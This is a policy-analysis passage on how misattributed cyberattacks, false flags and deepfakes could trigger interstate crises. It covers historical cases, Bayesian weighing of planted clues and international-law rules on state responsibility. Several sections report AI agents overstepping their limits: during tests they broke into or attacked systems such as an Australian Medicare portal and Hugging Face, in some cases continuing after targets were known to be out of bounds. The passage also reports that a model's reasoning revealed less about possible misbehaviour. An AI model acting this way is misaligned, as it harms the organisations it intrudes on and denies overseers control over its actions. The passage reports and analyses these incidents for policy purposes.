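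In 2001 and 2002 Gary McKinnon, a British man looking for proof that the American government was hiding UFOs, broke into US military computer systems. According to Szarejko and Arquilla, about 2,000 military computers were offline for days, and the intrusions affected American air defences and the logistics of the Atlantic Fleet. Pentagon officials wondered who was attacking them and who should face retribution. Some of this happened in the months after the September 11 attacks. Investigators traced McKinnon in 2002, and the United States spent a decade seeking his extradition until Britain refused in 2012.

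The earlier cases were mistakes or open questions about amateurs who had not tried to frame anyone, whereas the next two were false flags. On 8 April 2015 hackers knocked the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and filled its website and social media accounts with messages from a "CyberCaliphate" that claimed loyalty to the Islamic State. The claim was easy to believe because gunmen had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris three months before. By June, French investigators were looking at APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence, but France did not formally blame Russian military intelligence until 2025. The attack cost the broadcaster about €5 million in the first year.

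On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that security researchers named Olympic Destroyer took down the Games' website, the Wi-Fi and part of the ticketing system. Part of the malware closely matched the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, and some of the code resembled that of Chinese hackers. North Korea had just sent athletes and Kim Jong Un's sister to the Games, and an accusation could have ended the thaw between the two Koreas. The organisers confirmed the attack but refused to say who was behind it. In March, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged the link to Lazarus. A hidden record in the file indicated that its author had used a 1990s version of a programming tool, but the program needed features that did not exist until years later. The United States and Britain formally accused Russian military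 intelligence in October 2020.

### Why none of them became a military crisis

The damage was small and mostly reversible. Technicians had the Olympic systems running again by the next morning, and nobody died in any of the four cases. Governments therefore had no urgent reason to strike before investigators had finished. In the meantime, officials mostly kept their suspicions private, so they did not have to retract them publicly.

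It also mattered whom the victims suspected and who the hackers were. The false evidence in France pointed to the Islamic State, which the country was already bombing in Iraq. McKinnon and the 1998 hackers turned out to be individuals, whom the police could deal with.

France and South Korea also refrained from using force after the attacks on TV5Monde and the Olympics were traced to Russia. Players in wargames have shown similar restraint towards cyberattacks, so a false accusation over this kind of attack probably won't lead to military action either. A wrong attribution seems most dangerous when the attack does serious physical harm or when the two states are already close to war.

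Solar Sunrise came closest to meeting the second condition, because Washington was considering air strikes on Iraq, the country it suspected. On 23 February, two days before the FBI searches, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed an agreement with Iraq on weapons inspections, and the immediate danger of strikes passed. Without that agreement, American leaders might have had to decide whether to bomb Iraq while some of their advisers believed that Iraq was already attacking them. They would have had other reasons for the strikes, but the intrusions could have affected the timing or scale.

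By the formula in the previous section, though, these four cases only rule out a chance of crisis above about 53% per misread intrusion.

### How much should a planted clue matter?

Olympic Destroyer shows why investigators have to ask who could have left a clue as well as whom it points to. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point precisely. Suppose that someone has broken into a ministry and that only two states, A and B, could have done it. From their motives and past behaviour, investigators put the probability at 70% for A and 30% for B. They then find a fragment of code from B's known toolkit. The new probability that B is guilty is:

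P(B | clue) = P(B) × P(clue | B) / [P(B) × P(clue | B) + P(A) × P(clue | A)]

P(clue | B) is the chance of finding the fragment if B did it, say 50%. P(clue | A) is the chance of finding it if A did it. An investigator who doesn't consider a false flag might put this at 2%, to allow for coincidence. The probability that B did it is then 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.014), or 91%, so this one fragment has shifted suspicion from A to B.

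Now suppose that A might have planted it. The table shows how much this matters, again with invented numbers.

| Chance that A, if guilty, would plant the fragment | Chance of finding it if A is guilty | Probability that B is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 91% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 50% |
| 50% | 51% | 30% |

In the last row, investigators are about as likely to find the fragment whichever state is guilty, so finding it leaves their estimate at 30%. If AI makes convincing forgeries easy, clues that an intruder can copy will lose value in this way. Investigators will then disagree, often without saying so, about how likely each suspect is to plant evidence, and they have little data to settle the disagreement.

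More clues of the same kind may not help. Suppose investigators find three fragments. B would leave each one by accident half the time, while A, if it framed B at all, would plant all three. With a 20% chance of framing, the probability that B is guilty is about 21%, which is lower than before anyone found anything, because B would rarely be careless enough to leave all three. An investigator who treated the fragments as independent and ignored framing would put the probability of B's guilt above 99.9%.

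Evidence that is hard to fake can still settle who was responsible, so secret intelligence can matter more than a large amount of code. In the 50% case in the middle row, spies might then intercept a conversation in which A's officers discuss the ministry's network. If such an intercept has a 30% chance of turning up when A is guilty and a 1% chance when B is, the probability that B did it falls to about 3%.

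The example also leaves out everyone who works for no government, a mistake the Americans nearly made in 1998. A more realistic list would include criminals, bored teenagers and AI agents acting without orders, such as the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026.

### The outages of November 2026

A government can also mistake a breakdown for an attack before it has a suspect. In November 2026, American officials faced several breakdowns within a week. On the 11th, a fault cut off Microsoft email and other services around the world. On the 13th, a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on the 16th. On the 17th, some Apple services failed, as did an internal National Security Agency (NSA) network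 that carries classified information. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes jokes and conspiracy theories on social media.

Officials quickly ruled out an attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on the 17th that the failures were neither a cyberattack nor "a coordinated effort by a nation-state". According to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the failures "completely unrelated" the same day, and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also saw no sign of foreign interference. This bipartisan agreement would have made it harder to accuse the administration of hiding an attack. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack*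 (2026) repeated the message the next day.

The administration had been less consistent a few days before. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had suggested on television, citing unnamed technology executives, that AI might have been responsible. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that he then told Congress he was "98 percent confident" that foreign adversaries had nothing to do with it.

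AI played at most an indirect part in either failure. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI had not caused it. Clayton said the NSA's failure was caused by urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language used by many websites, after AI had helped find serious flaws in it. If AI keeps exposing flaws at this rate, agencies will rush out patches more often, causing more sudden failures that look like sabotage.

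This was a fairly easy case because the operators soon found faults in their own systems. Taken literally, Mullin's figure leaves a 2% chance that an adversary was involved, which a government can tolerate in an ordinary week. During a standoff over Taiwan, officials would be much more inclined to suspect an attack from the start, and they might not feel able to wait for engineers to find the cause.

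A week later, a real intrusion came to light in an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. On 24 November, Backus and Miller (2026) reported in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* that it was still unclear who had breached it or how. By 4 December, American officials had told *The New York Times* they were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had done it, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). They also suspected hackers linked to China of breaching the FBI's national crime database.

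The hackers apparently used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), lets them target several organisations. Faisal (2026) notes in *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* that a Chinese engineer had released it that summer for testing defences. Constantin (2026) writes in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that an expert at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told reporters that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools.

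The tool's origin is weak evidence by itself. Artex is open source, so anyone can use it, and someone who wanted to frame China would have good reason to choose it. The officials presumably have better evidence, but "affiliated with China" still leaves open whether Beijing ordered the intrusions. For now, a newspaper report commits Washington to less than a formal accusation would, leaving it freer to keep investigating or retaliate quietly.

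## AI agents that break into foreign systems unbidden

In most of the intrusions described so far, somebody chose the target. During 2026, AI companies found that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, or tried to, while doing ordinary work. Such an intrusion can look much like espionage to the victim, but an investigator who traces it to the right company will find that nobody ordered it.

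### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines. The model behind the agent was not available to the public and lacked the usual safeguards. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then got past the controls on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal popular with researchers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament, places this between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Canberra time.

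Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme, but the portal holds only aggregate figures and is separate from the systems that store patients' records. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read some internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached personal information or passwords, deleted anything or kept its access. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the data had not been behind "a particularly high fence", but that the government was worried because nobody had asked the agent to access it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

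Australia's security agencies did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it on 11 August, while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days before the company noticed and 30 more before it gave warning. The warning was an email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

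The choice of a public mailbox annoyed ministers as much as the delay did. Stone points out that OpenAI had roughly 75 staff in Australia and had hired lobbyists there. A senior government figure told him the company knew their phone numbers. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before the warning came, though he did not know whether Altman was aware of the breach at the time.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September in New York, where he and Altman were attending the UN General Assembly. He had phoned Altman to express "extreme concern" and said the company had taken "way too long". Egypt Independent's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026), a republished CNN story, adds that the agents may have affected three other systems: the health statistics institute, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and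 the Victorian health department. Officials did not think the institute's site had been breached.

### How Canberra and Washington responded

The Australian government treated the breach as a problem of company regulation. It closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems, set up a taskforce and asked the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, to help with the forensic work. On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a review. Its *Terms of Reference* covered reporting duties, the handling of incidents within government, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter companies.

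OpenAI apologised four days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney without Altman. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon described new measures to prevent a repeat. The company also conceded that its first responses "fell short", according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026).

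On 10 November the government announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose financial penalties. It also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", as reported in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It remained unclear whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

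The breach was only one reason for the new rules. Albanese had promised national AI laws for early 2027 before the public knew about it, at a press conference in Sydney after a meeting with state leaders (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*). According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), the breach strengthened the case for making companies report such incidents and brought more scrutiny to data-centre approvals and technology ties with the United States.

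Albanese complained to Altman, and none of these measures targeted the American government. On 24 September, the day after the announcement in New York, Altman attended a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, so the company had apparently kept its standing in Washington. The administration had little reason to defend the intrusion or apologise for it, and agents had also tried to get into American government sites.

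PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* has the most relevant finding for a future crisis: Australia's procedures work well for malicious hacking but are "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Because officials weren't sure how new the incident was, they did not consider its strategic implications early on. Technicians were looking for a flaw to fix, and for several days nobody was responsible for asking what it meant that a foreign company's software had broken in. Because the other country was an ally, this delay did little harm and may have helped, since ministers did not have to respond before the basic facts were known.

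### Other intrusions in 2026

The breach that first alarmed the industry took place in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune's (2026) timeline, the activity leading up to it began in May, and the main attack started on 8 July and peaked between the 11th and the 13th. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attackers had touched its data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on the 19th, and on the 20th the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

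So the culprit did not know it was responsible until four days after the victim went public. Hugging Face had meanwhile suspected a deliberate attack by another leading AI developer, "presumably" a Chinese one, according to Open Forum's *Running amok*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later joked that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated, and that this turned out to be right. He named no country in the joke, so the reference to China may be the writer's inference. If the company did suspect a Chinese developer, this was a small version of the mistake that matters most here, in which the victim of an accident blames a foreign rival for a planned attack.

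Anthropic disclosed in August that its agents, too, had attacked another organisation's infrastructure, and that the attacks had continued for hours after its own logs showed the target was out of bounds. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, found further cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute had not told the models to stay off the internet. Its researchers could not yet say "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", or how far it had behaved as though the scenario were fictional.

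Many attempts failed, including some that Transluce, a research lab, found going back to at least March. Agents flooded a University of New Mexico collection with requests because they could not retrieve a photograph, and targeted the website Data USA for statistics about the University of Iowa. Others tried to break into American and Canadian government websites. The evidence pointed to Google and OpenAI agents, but researchers could not say with confidence who was responsible, according to Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026). Worryingly, outsiders could not determine responsibility even for large American companies that were cooperating with investigations.

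In several of these cases, an agent could not answer a question by ordinary means and looked for another way to get the answer. It chose its target because the answer seemed to be there, not for political reasons. Most such incidents are trivial because most of the questions are trivial. But an agent with a question about a country's electricity grid, missile tests or uranium stocks could end up on a much more sensitive server in the same way. More cases will probably come to light, since OpenAI still has petabytes of logs to review, according to Altman.

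### Why the Medicare case stayed a dispute with a company

The Medicare breach stopped at the fourth of the seven steps from event to crisis, where a government infers intent. The Australian government never believed that the US government had ordered the breach. The United States is Australia's closest ally, and its spies would be unlikely to risk that relationship for statistics on drug subsidies. OpenAI had also admitted what happened, handed over the details of the flaw and briefed officials. And because the agent had left the system three months earlier, ministers could wait for an explanation.

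If the agent had belonged to a Chinese or Russian company, Australia would have found it much harder to believe that the intrusion was unintended. This affects the fourth step most, and also the third, because officials would be quicker to treat the company as an arm of its government. The effect can be illustrated using Bayes' rule and invented numbers. Suppose that an intruder takes some spending statistics and leaves, and that intruders acting on a government's orders behave like this 5% of the time, while stray agents do so 50% of the time. If Australia starts with a 1% suspicion that the foreign government ordered the intrusion, as it might with an ally, this evidence lowers it to about 0.1%. If it starts at 90%, as it might with a rival, the same evidence lowers it only to about 47%, so Australia would still consider a government order about as likely as a stray agent.

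**A military network.** An intruder that reads files in an air-defence system could be preparing to disable it. Intelligence services seek out military networks, while research agents seldom have reason to, so the choice of target becomes evidence of intent at the fourth step. The intrusion also adds to the pressure at the fifth step, because commanders may fear that their equipment won't work if they wait. But armed forces generally watch these networks more closely and keep the most important ones off the public internet, so an agent on an ordinary research task should find them harder to reach.

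If OpenAI had not admitted the breach, a crisis could have become either less or more likely. Australia's agencies had missed the breach, so the matter might well have ended at the second step. But Transluce was independently finding traces of agents' activity, and a breach looks worse when outsiders discover it than when the company responsible reports it. OpenAI's silence would then have become evidence at the fourth step. Its 30-day delay had a mild effect of this kind. Stone describes a belief inside the Australian government that the company had managed officials instead of telling them the full story. If the company had been from a rival state, the same delay would probably have looked like a cover-up.

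A standoff already under way mainly affects the fifth and sixth steps, where pressure builds and the government responds. Services Australia took five days after the email to confirm that the flaw was real, and the government took twelve to feel sure of what the agent had done. During a naval confrontation, ministers might have only hours for the fourth step, which would also be harder because they would be more inclined to suspect an attack.

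These conditions would often occur together. A government in a standoff is facing a rival, and the rival's companies may be under orders to admit nothing. The Medicare case is therefore good evidence of how allies handle an unbidden intrusion, but weak evidence of how other states would.

### When a state answers for a company's agent

Under international law, a state is responsible for an act only if the act counts as its own and breaks one of its obligations. The main rules for deciding whether an act counts as a state's own are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as existing law.

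A private company's conduct does not normally count as its government's, and neither a headquarters in the country nor state ownership changes that by itself. There are three main exceptions:

- The law gives the company some governmental authority, such as running a prison, and it is acting in that role (Article 5).
- The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8). The International Court of Justice has set a high bar for control. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but had not been shown to have "effective control" of the operations in which they committed abuses.
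- The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11). The students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not acting for Iran at first, but the court held that the occupation became Iran's act once its leaders endorsed it.

None of these fits the Medicare breach. A harder case would be an agent that breaks into a foreign system unbidden while its company is working for a government. According to the commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private contractor does not generally bear the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. This may do little to reassure the victim, which cannot see the instructions.

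The answer is different if the armed forces or an intelligence agency run the agent, because a state is responsible for its own organs (Article 4), even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders (Article 7). The articles do not generally require intent, so if a navy's AI agent broke into a foreign ministry's network, the state would be responsible even if no officer had ordered it. The articles were written with people in mind and do not mention software, so this assumes that lawyers would treat an agent as a tool of whoever runs it. That reading seems natural but is untested.

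The intrusion must also break a rule of international law, and the Medicare breach might not have done so even if Washington had ordered it. International law has no general ban on spying, and governments disagree about whether entering another state's computers without causing damage violates its sovereignty. France has said that it can, while Britain has argued that no separate rule prohibits it.

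A state can also be at fault for what it fails to stop. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in Albanian waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though it did not decide who laid them. It held that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A state meets this duty, known as due diligence, by making reasonable efforts, even if they fail. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of international lawyers, applies the duty to cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for another state, but most of the group rejected a general duty to monitor networks for such operations in advance.

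Governments disagree about whether the duty applies online. Australia has said publicly that a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and can end it. The United States has said it has not found enough state practice to support a general legal obligation. On either view, the United States probably did not breach the duty in the Medicare case. The harm was slight, the intrusion had ended long before OpenAI knew of it, and nobody has suggested that American officials knew earlier.

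The next case may be less clear, because the American government would find it harder to plead ignorance. Since the disclosures of July to October 2026, it has known that its companies' agents sometimes break into foreign systems. Whether such general knowledge is enough to make it responsible is debatable, because the Corfu Channel judgment concerned knowledge of one particular minefield.

International law gives governments a reason to be careful about retaliation. A state may take countermeasures, meaning steps that would otherwise be illegal, only against a state that is responsible for a wrong. If it misjudges who was responsible, it may break the law itself. A government could do so by shutting down a rival's satellites in response to a private company's stray agent. Leaders who believe that an attack is under way may not give this risk much weight.

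### Hostile effects without hostile intent

Cory Alpert, a researcher at the University of Melbourne who worked in the Biden White House, argues in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that cases like this undermine a basic assumption of security policy, that a hostile act results from somebody's hostile decision. Governments also use the nationality of the company or hacker as a guide to whose decision it was. Neither inference is safe when an AI agent can commit a hostile act that nobody decided on. Australia had weeks to work this out, but in an acute crisis leaders may have minutes. Alpert expects the problem to grow as armed forces hand more decisions to machines that register only an act's effects, and thinks that without guardrails a real security crisis is "only a matter of time".

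Alpert seems right that unordered acts that look like espionage are new, or at least much more common than they were. An AI agent that meets a barrier, tries several ways round it and reads the files on the other side leaves much the same traces as a spy. Unordered acts in general are old. Soldiers have fired without permission and weapons have gone astray in every era, which is why theorists already had a category for accidental escalation, but a stray missile looks like an accident.

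A stronger objection is that people did make decisions. Alpert writes that the model acted "of its own volition", but OpenAI chose to run it without the usual safeguards and with internet access. Stone cites a New York Times report that employees warned months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, and were ignored. Nobody intended to enter an Australian server, but that makes the breach closer to negligence than to an act for which nobody is responsible. Governments have long dealt with negligent foreign companies, and can fine them, sue them or demand compensation without treating their home countries as enemies.

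Alpert's comparison with a rival also fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Alpert argues that if the agent had been Russian or Chinese, Australia would "rightfully" have assumed a deliberate political choice. But if any company's agents can stray, a Chinese company's can too, and the assumption would sometimes be wrong. The comparison works better as a prediction of how governments would react than as advice on how they should.

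In principle, it could be easier to prove that an AI agent's intrusion was unintended than to prove the same of a person's, a hopeful possibility that Alpert does not discuss. A company that runs an agent usually has a record of the task it set and of what the agent did at each stage, and few human spies leave anything so complete. But the company would have to share the record promptly, and the victim would have to believe it. Stone notes that the companies hold almost all the evidence, and their records may be getting less informative. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's own tests of its new model, Astra, found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. A hostile government could also order an intrusion and forge a log that shows an innocent research task. Australia could take OpenAI's account largely on trust, but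 it would have much less reason to accept the same files from a company in Moscow or Beijing.

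## Fabricated videos and statements in elections and border standoffs

A fabricated video or statement can lead to a crisis by deceiving officials directly, so that a minister or a general acts on something that never happened. It can also deceive the public and the press, and officials may then feel bound to act even if they know or suspect that it is fake.

Deceiving officials and deceiving the public require different remedies. A minister who has received a forged threat needs one reliable phone call to the person who supposedly made it. Correcting a belief that millions of people hold takes longer, and some of them will not accept a correction from a government. Deceiving officials distorts the third and fourth of the seven steps, where a government decides who did what and why, while deceiving the public adds to the pressure at the fifth.

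### Fakes that deceived officials

On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from a man who said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action. Pakistan's air force went on "highest alert" for 24 hours, according to Reuters. The Hindu reported that it also scrambled fighter jets and that Pakistan asked Western governments to restrain India. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, rang Mukherjee to ask about the threat, and he told her he had never phoned Zardari. Mukherjee said in *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) that when other countries told India about the call, India immediately told Pakistan that he had not made it.

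The two governments then argued about the hoax. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story, reported that investigators did not know whether the call came from a prankster, someone in the Indian ministry or someone inside Pakistan. India accused Pakistan of leaking the story to distract from Pakistani citizens' part in the Mumbai attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax-call claim* (2008). Pakistan already had reason to fear an Indian strike and might have raised its alert level anyway, but the call probably explains why it did so that night.

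The caller managed this without AI. He reportedly tried to reach Rice too, but checks by American officials stopped him. Cloning software could now produce a much better imitation of Mukherjee's voice, but a rule that officials must hang up and call back on a known number would work however good the imitation was.

On 20 December 2016 an obscure website, AWDNews, published a fake story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the job that May, and its headline did not match its first paragraph, as Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) points out. Three days later Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, warned on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry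 replied in less than a day that Ya'alon had never made the threat, according to Egypt Independent, and Asif deleted the tweet.

The fake clearly caused Asif's warning, since nothing suggests he had been looking for a quarrel with Israel, but its only effect was a tweet. The two countries are far apart and had no confrontation under way. They had no diplomatic relations, which may be why the correction came over Twitter and not from an ambassador. Meyer warns in *Fake News, Real Consequences* that a similar mistake during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous. The 2008 call supports this, because a cruder deception prompted an air force to act at a tense moment.

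### The Ems telegram and the Gulf blockade

In July 1870 France and Prussia were quarrelling over a plan to put a relative of the Prussian king on the Spanish throne. The candidate withdrew on 12 July, but France also wanted a promise that he would never stand again. The next day its ambassador, Count Benedetti, asked King Wilhelm for this at the spa town of Ems. The king refused, firmly but politely, and later sent an aide to tell Benedetti that he had nothing more to say on the matter.

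An official telegraphed an account of this to Otto von Bismarck, the king's chief minister, with permission to publish it. Bismarck edited the text, almost entirely by cutting, so that the king seemed to have snubbed the ambassador. The published version was therefore closer to a misleadingly cut video than to a deepfake. He later wrote that he had expected it to work on the French like a red rag on a bull. Paris newspapers carried the story on 14 July, crowds called for war, and France declared war on 19 July.

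The telegram influenced the French government mainly through public opinion. French ministers had Benedetti's own reports, which described no insult, and on 14 July they hesitated for hours between mobilising and calling for an international congress. But they had been publicly threatening Prussia for a week, and it was hard to back down while the newspapers were full of a national humiliation. Without the telegram, the cabinet might have treated the candidate's withdrawal as a victory, so it was more than a pretext. It had such an effect because Bismarck and several French ministers were willing to go to war.

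Qatar's case in 2017 looks much more like a pretext. On 24 May hackers posted on the state news agency's website invented quotations in which the emir praised Hamas and called Iran an Islamic power. Qatar said it sent out alerts within 45 minutes calling the story a hoax, according to The Week's *UAE reportedly arranged hacking of Qatari government sites*. Other Gulf states rejected this explanation. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Bahrain cut diplomatic and transport ties with Qatar, according to Gulf Times' *UAE arranged for hacking of Qatar govt sites*. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

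Twelve days passed between the hoax and the break, ample time to check whether the emir had made the statements. Three of the four governments had already withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar for several months in 2014 over similar complaints. The demands that the four issued in June 2017 dealt with Iran, a Turkish military base and the broadcaster Al Jazeera, and hardly depended on the quotations. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that, according to American intelligence officials, the UAE had orchestrated the hack. Associated Press' *US intelligence* (2017) describes the planted story as a pretext for the crisis. According to DW, the Emirati foreign affairs minister, Anwar Gargash, told an audience in London that the report was untrue.

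If the American officials were right, at least one of the four governments knew from the start that the emir had not made the statements. The fake may have affected the timing of the blockade and helped to justify it to the public. But it probably did not create the wish to punish Qatar, and even an immediate denial would not have removed it.

### The fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 while false images spread in both countries. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, and the two sides exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, had examined about 70 false posts by the end of the first day, according to Reuters Institute's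 *Truth is the casualty* (2025).

The deepfake with the most obvious military content showed Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, admitting that India had shot down two Pakistani jets. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by the disinformation research group ISD, found that its maker had altered footage from 2024. The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025) found that the clip also contained genuine footage of a news conference, with a shot of the crowd to hide the join. An Indian journalist and the channel Sudarshan News shared it. The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* reported that it reached prime-time debates before anyone had debunked it. An open-source intelligence account warned on 8 May, within about a day of the video's appearance, that it looked altered.

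Other deepfakes showed Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, conceding defeat, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, apologising to Pakistan. Pakistani accounts ran a long campaign of AI images showing an Indian pilot, Shivangi Singh, in captivity. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) and ISD both recorded how widely many of the fakes spread on X. The corrections in the table are Community Notes, which X's users write and rate. Each view count is for a single post.

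| What the post showed or said | How it was made | Views | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Rawalpindi stadium in ruins | AI image | 9.6 million | None |
| Chaudhry admitting the loss of two jets | AI-altered video | 825,000 | None |
| Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" | AI-altered video | 793,000 | Within a day |
| Karachi's port on fire | Footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
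| Karachi's port "in ashes" | Text only | 2 million | None |
| A Pakistani government threat to retaliate | Montage with video-game footage | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |

Most of the false content was not AI-made, though nobody has published a reliable percentage. Khan and colleagues collected 1,200 posts and found that recycled footage was the most common form on both sides. People passed off footage of the bombing of Gaza, the war in Ukraine and old training exercises as that week's fighting. The researchers searched for claims that fact-checkers had already identified, so their sample can't show how common each kind was across social media. AI did produce the most viral image of the conflict, the ruined stadium. Video tools have improved considerably since then, so AI would probably account for a larger share of the false content in a similar conflict today.

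False television reports did as much damage as any deepfake. At least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on Karachi's port that never happened, after the claim spread on social media. A cabinet minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared the same false news with a picture of a 2023 naval drill. The port's X account then announced "heavy damage", a post the port blamed on hackers. Other channels falsely reported that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest and that Indian troops had taken Islamabad. On 9 May an anchor on Times Now Navbharat clapped his hands and told viewers that Indian forces had entered Pakistan.

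Jency Jacob, who edits the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, thinks a shortage of official news was partly to blame. India's first press conferences included images of the strikes and seemed to satisfy the public. The government then released little more, so channels that needed something to show picked up what was on social media.

### Did the fakes affect any military decision?

No public evidence links a military decision in May 2025 to a fake. Khan and colleagues conclude that disinformation pressured leaders into "increasingly rigid postures", but name no decision that changed. Their organisation makes a stronger claim in the title of its Tech Policy Press article, *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*. The order of events suggests otherwise. India struck on 7 May in response to the killings at Pahalgam, before most of the deepfakes appeared. The two governments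 agreed to a ceasefire the day after Indian television announced an invasion.

The content of the fakes also limited the danger. Pakistan's leaders could see that Islamabad had not fallen and that Karachi's port had not been destroyed. A government is much easier to deceive about its rival's intentions, which it cannot observe directly, and the hoax caller of 2008 exploited this. Almost none of the widely shared fakes of May 2025 showed a leader or general ordering a new attack. The Trump video was a partial exception, but it appeared on 1 May and its threat was conditional.

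Most of the fakes made it look as if the viewer's own side was winning. Pratik Sinha of Alt News, another Indian fact-checking site, said the news media were mainly addressing audiences at home. A public that believes it has won may accept a ceasefire fairly easily, whereas a fake massacre would create demands for revenge. But false victories can also make people want to keep fighting, like the anchor who said it would be fun if the navy set fire to Karachi's port. If a minister took a harder line because of what voters were watching, the public record might never show it.

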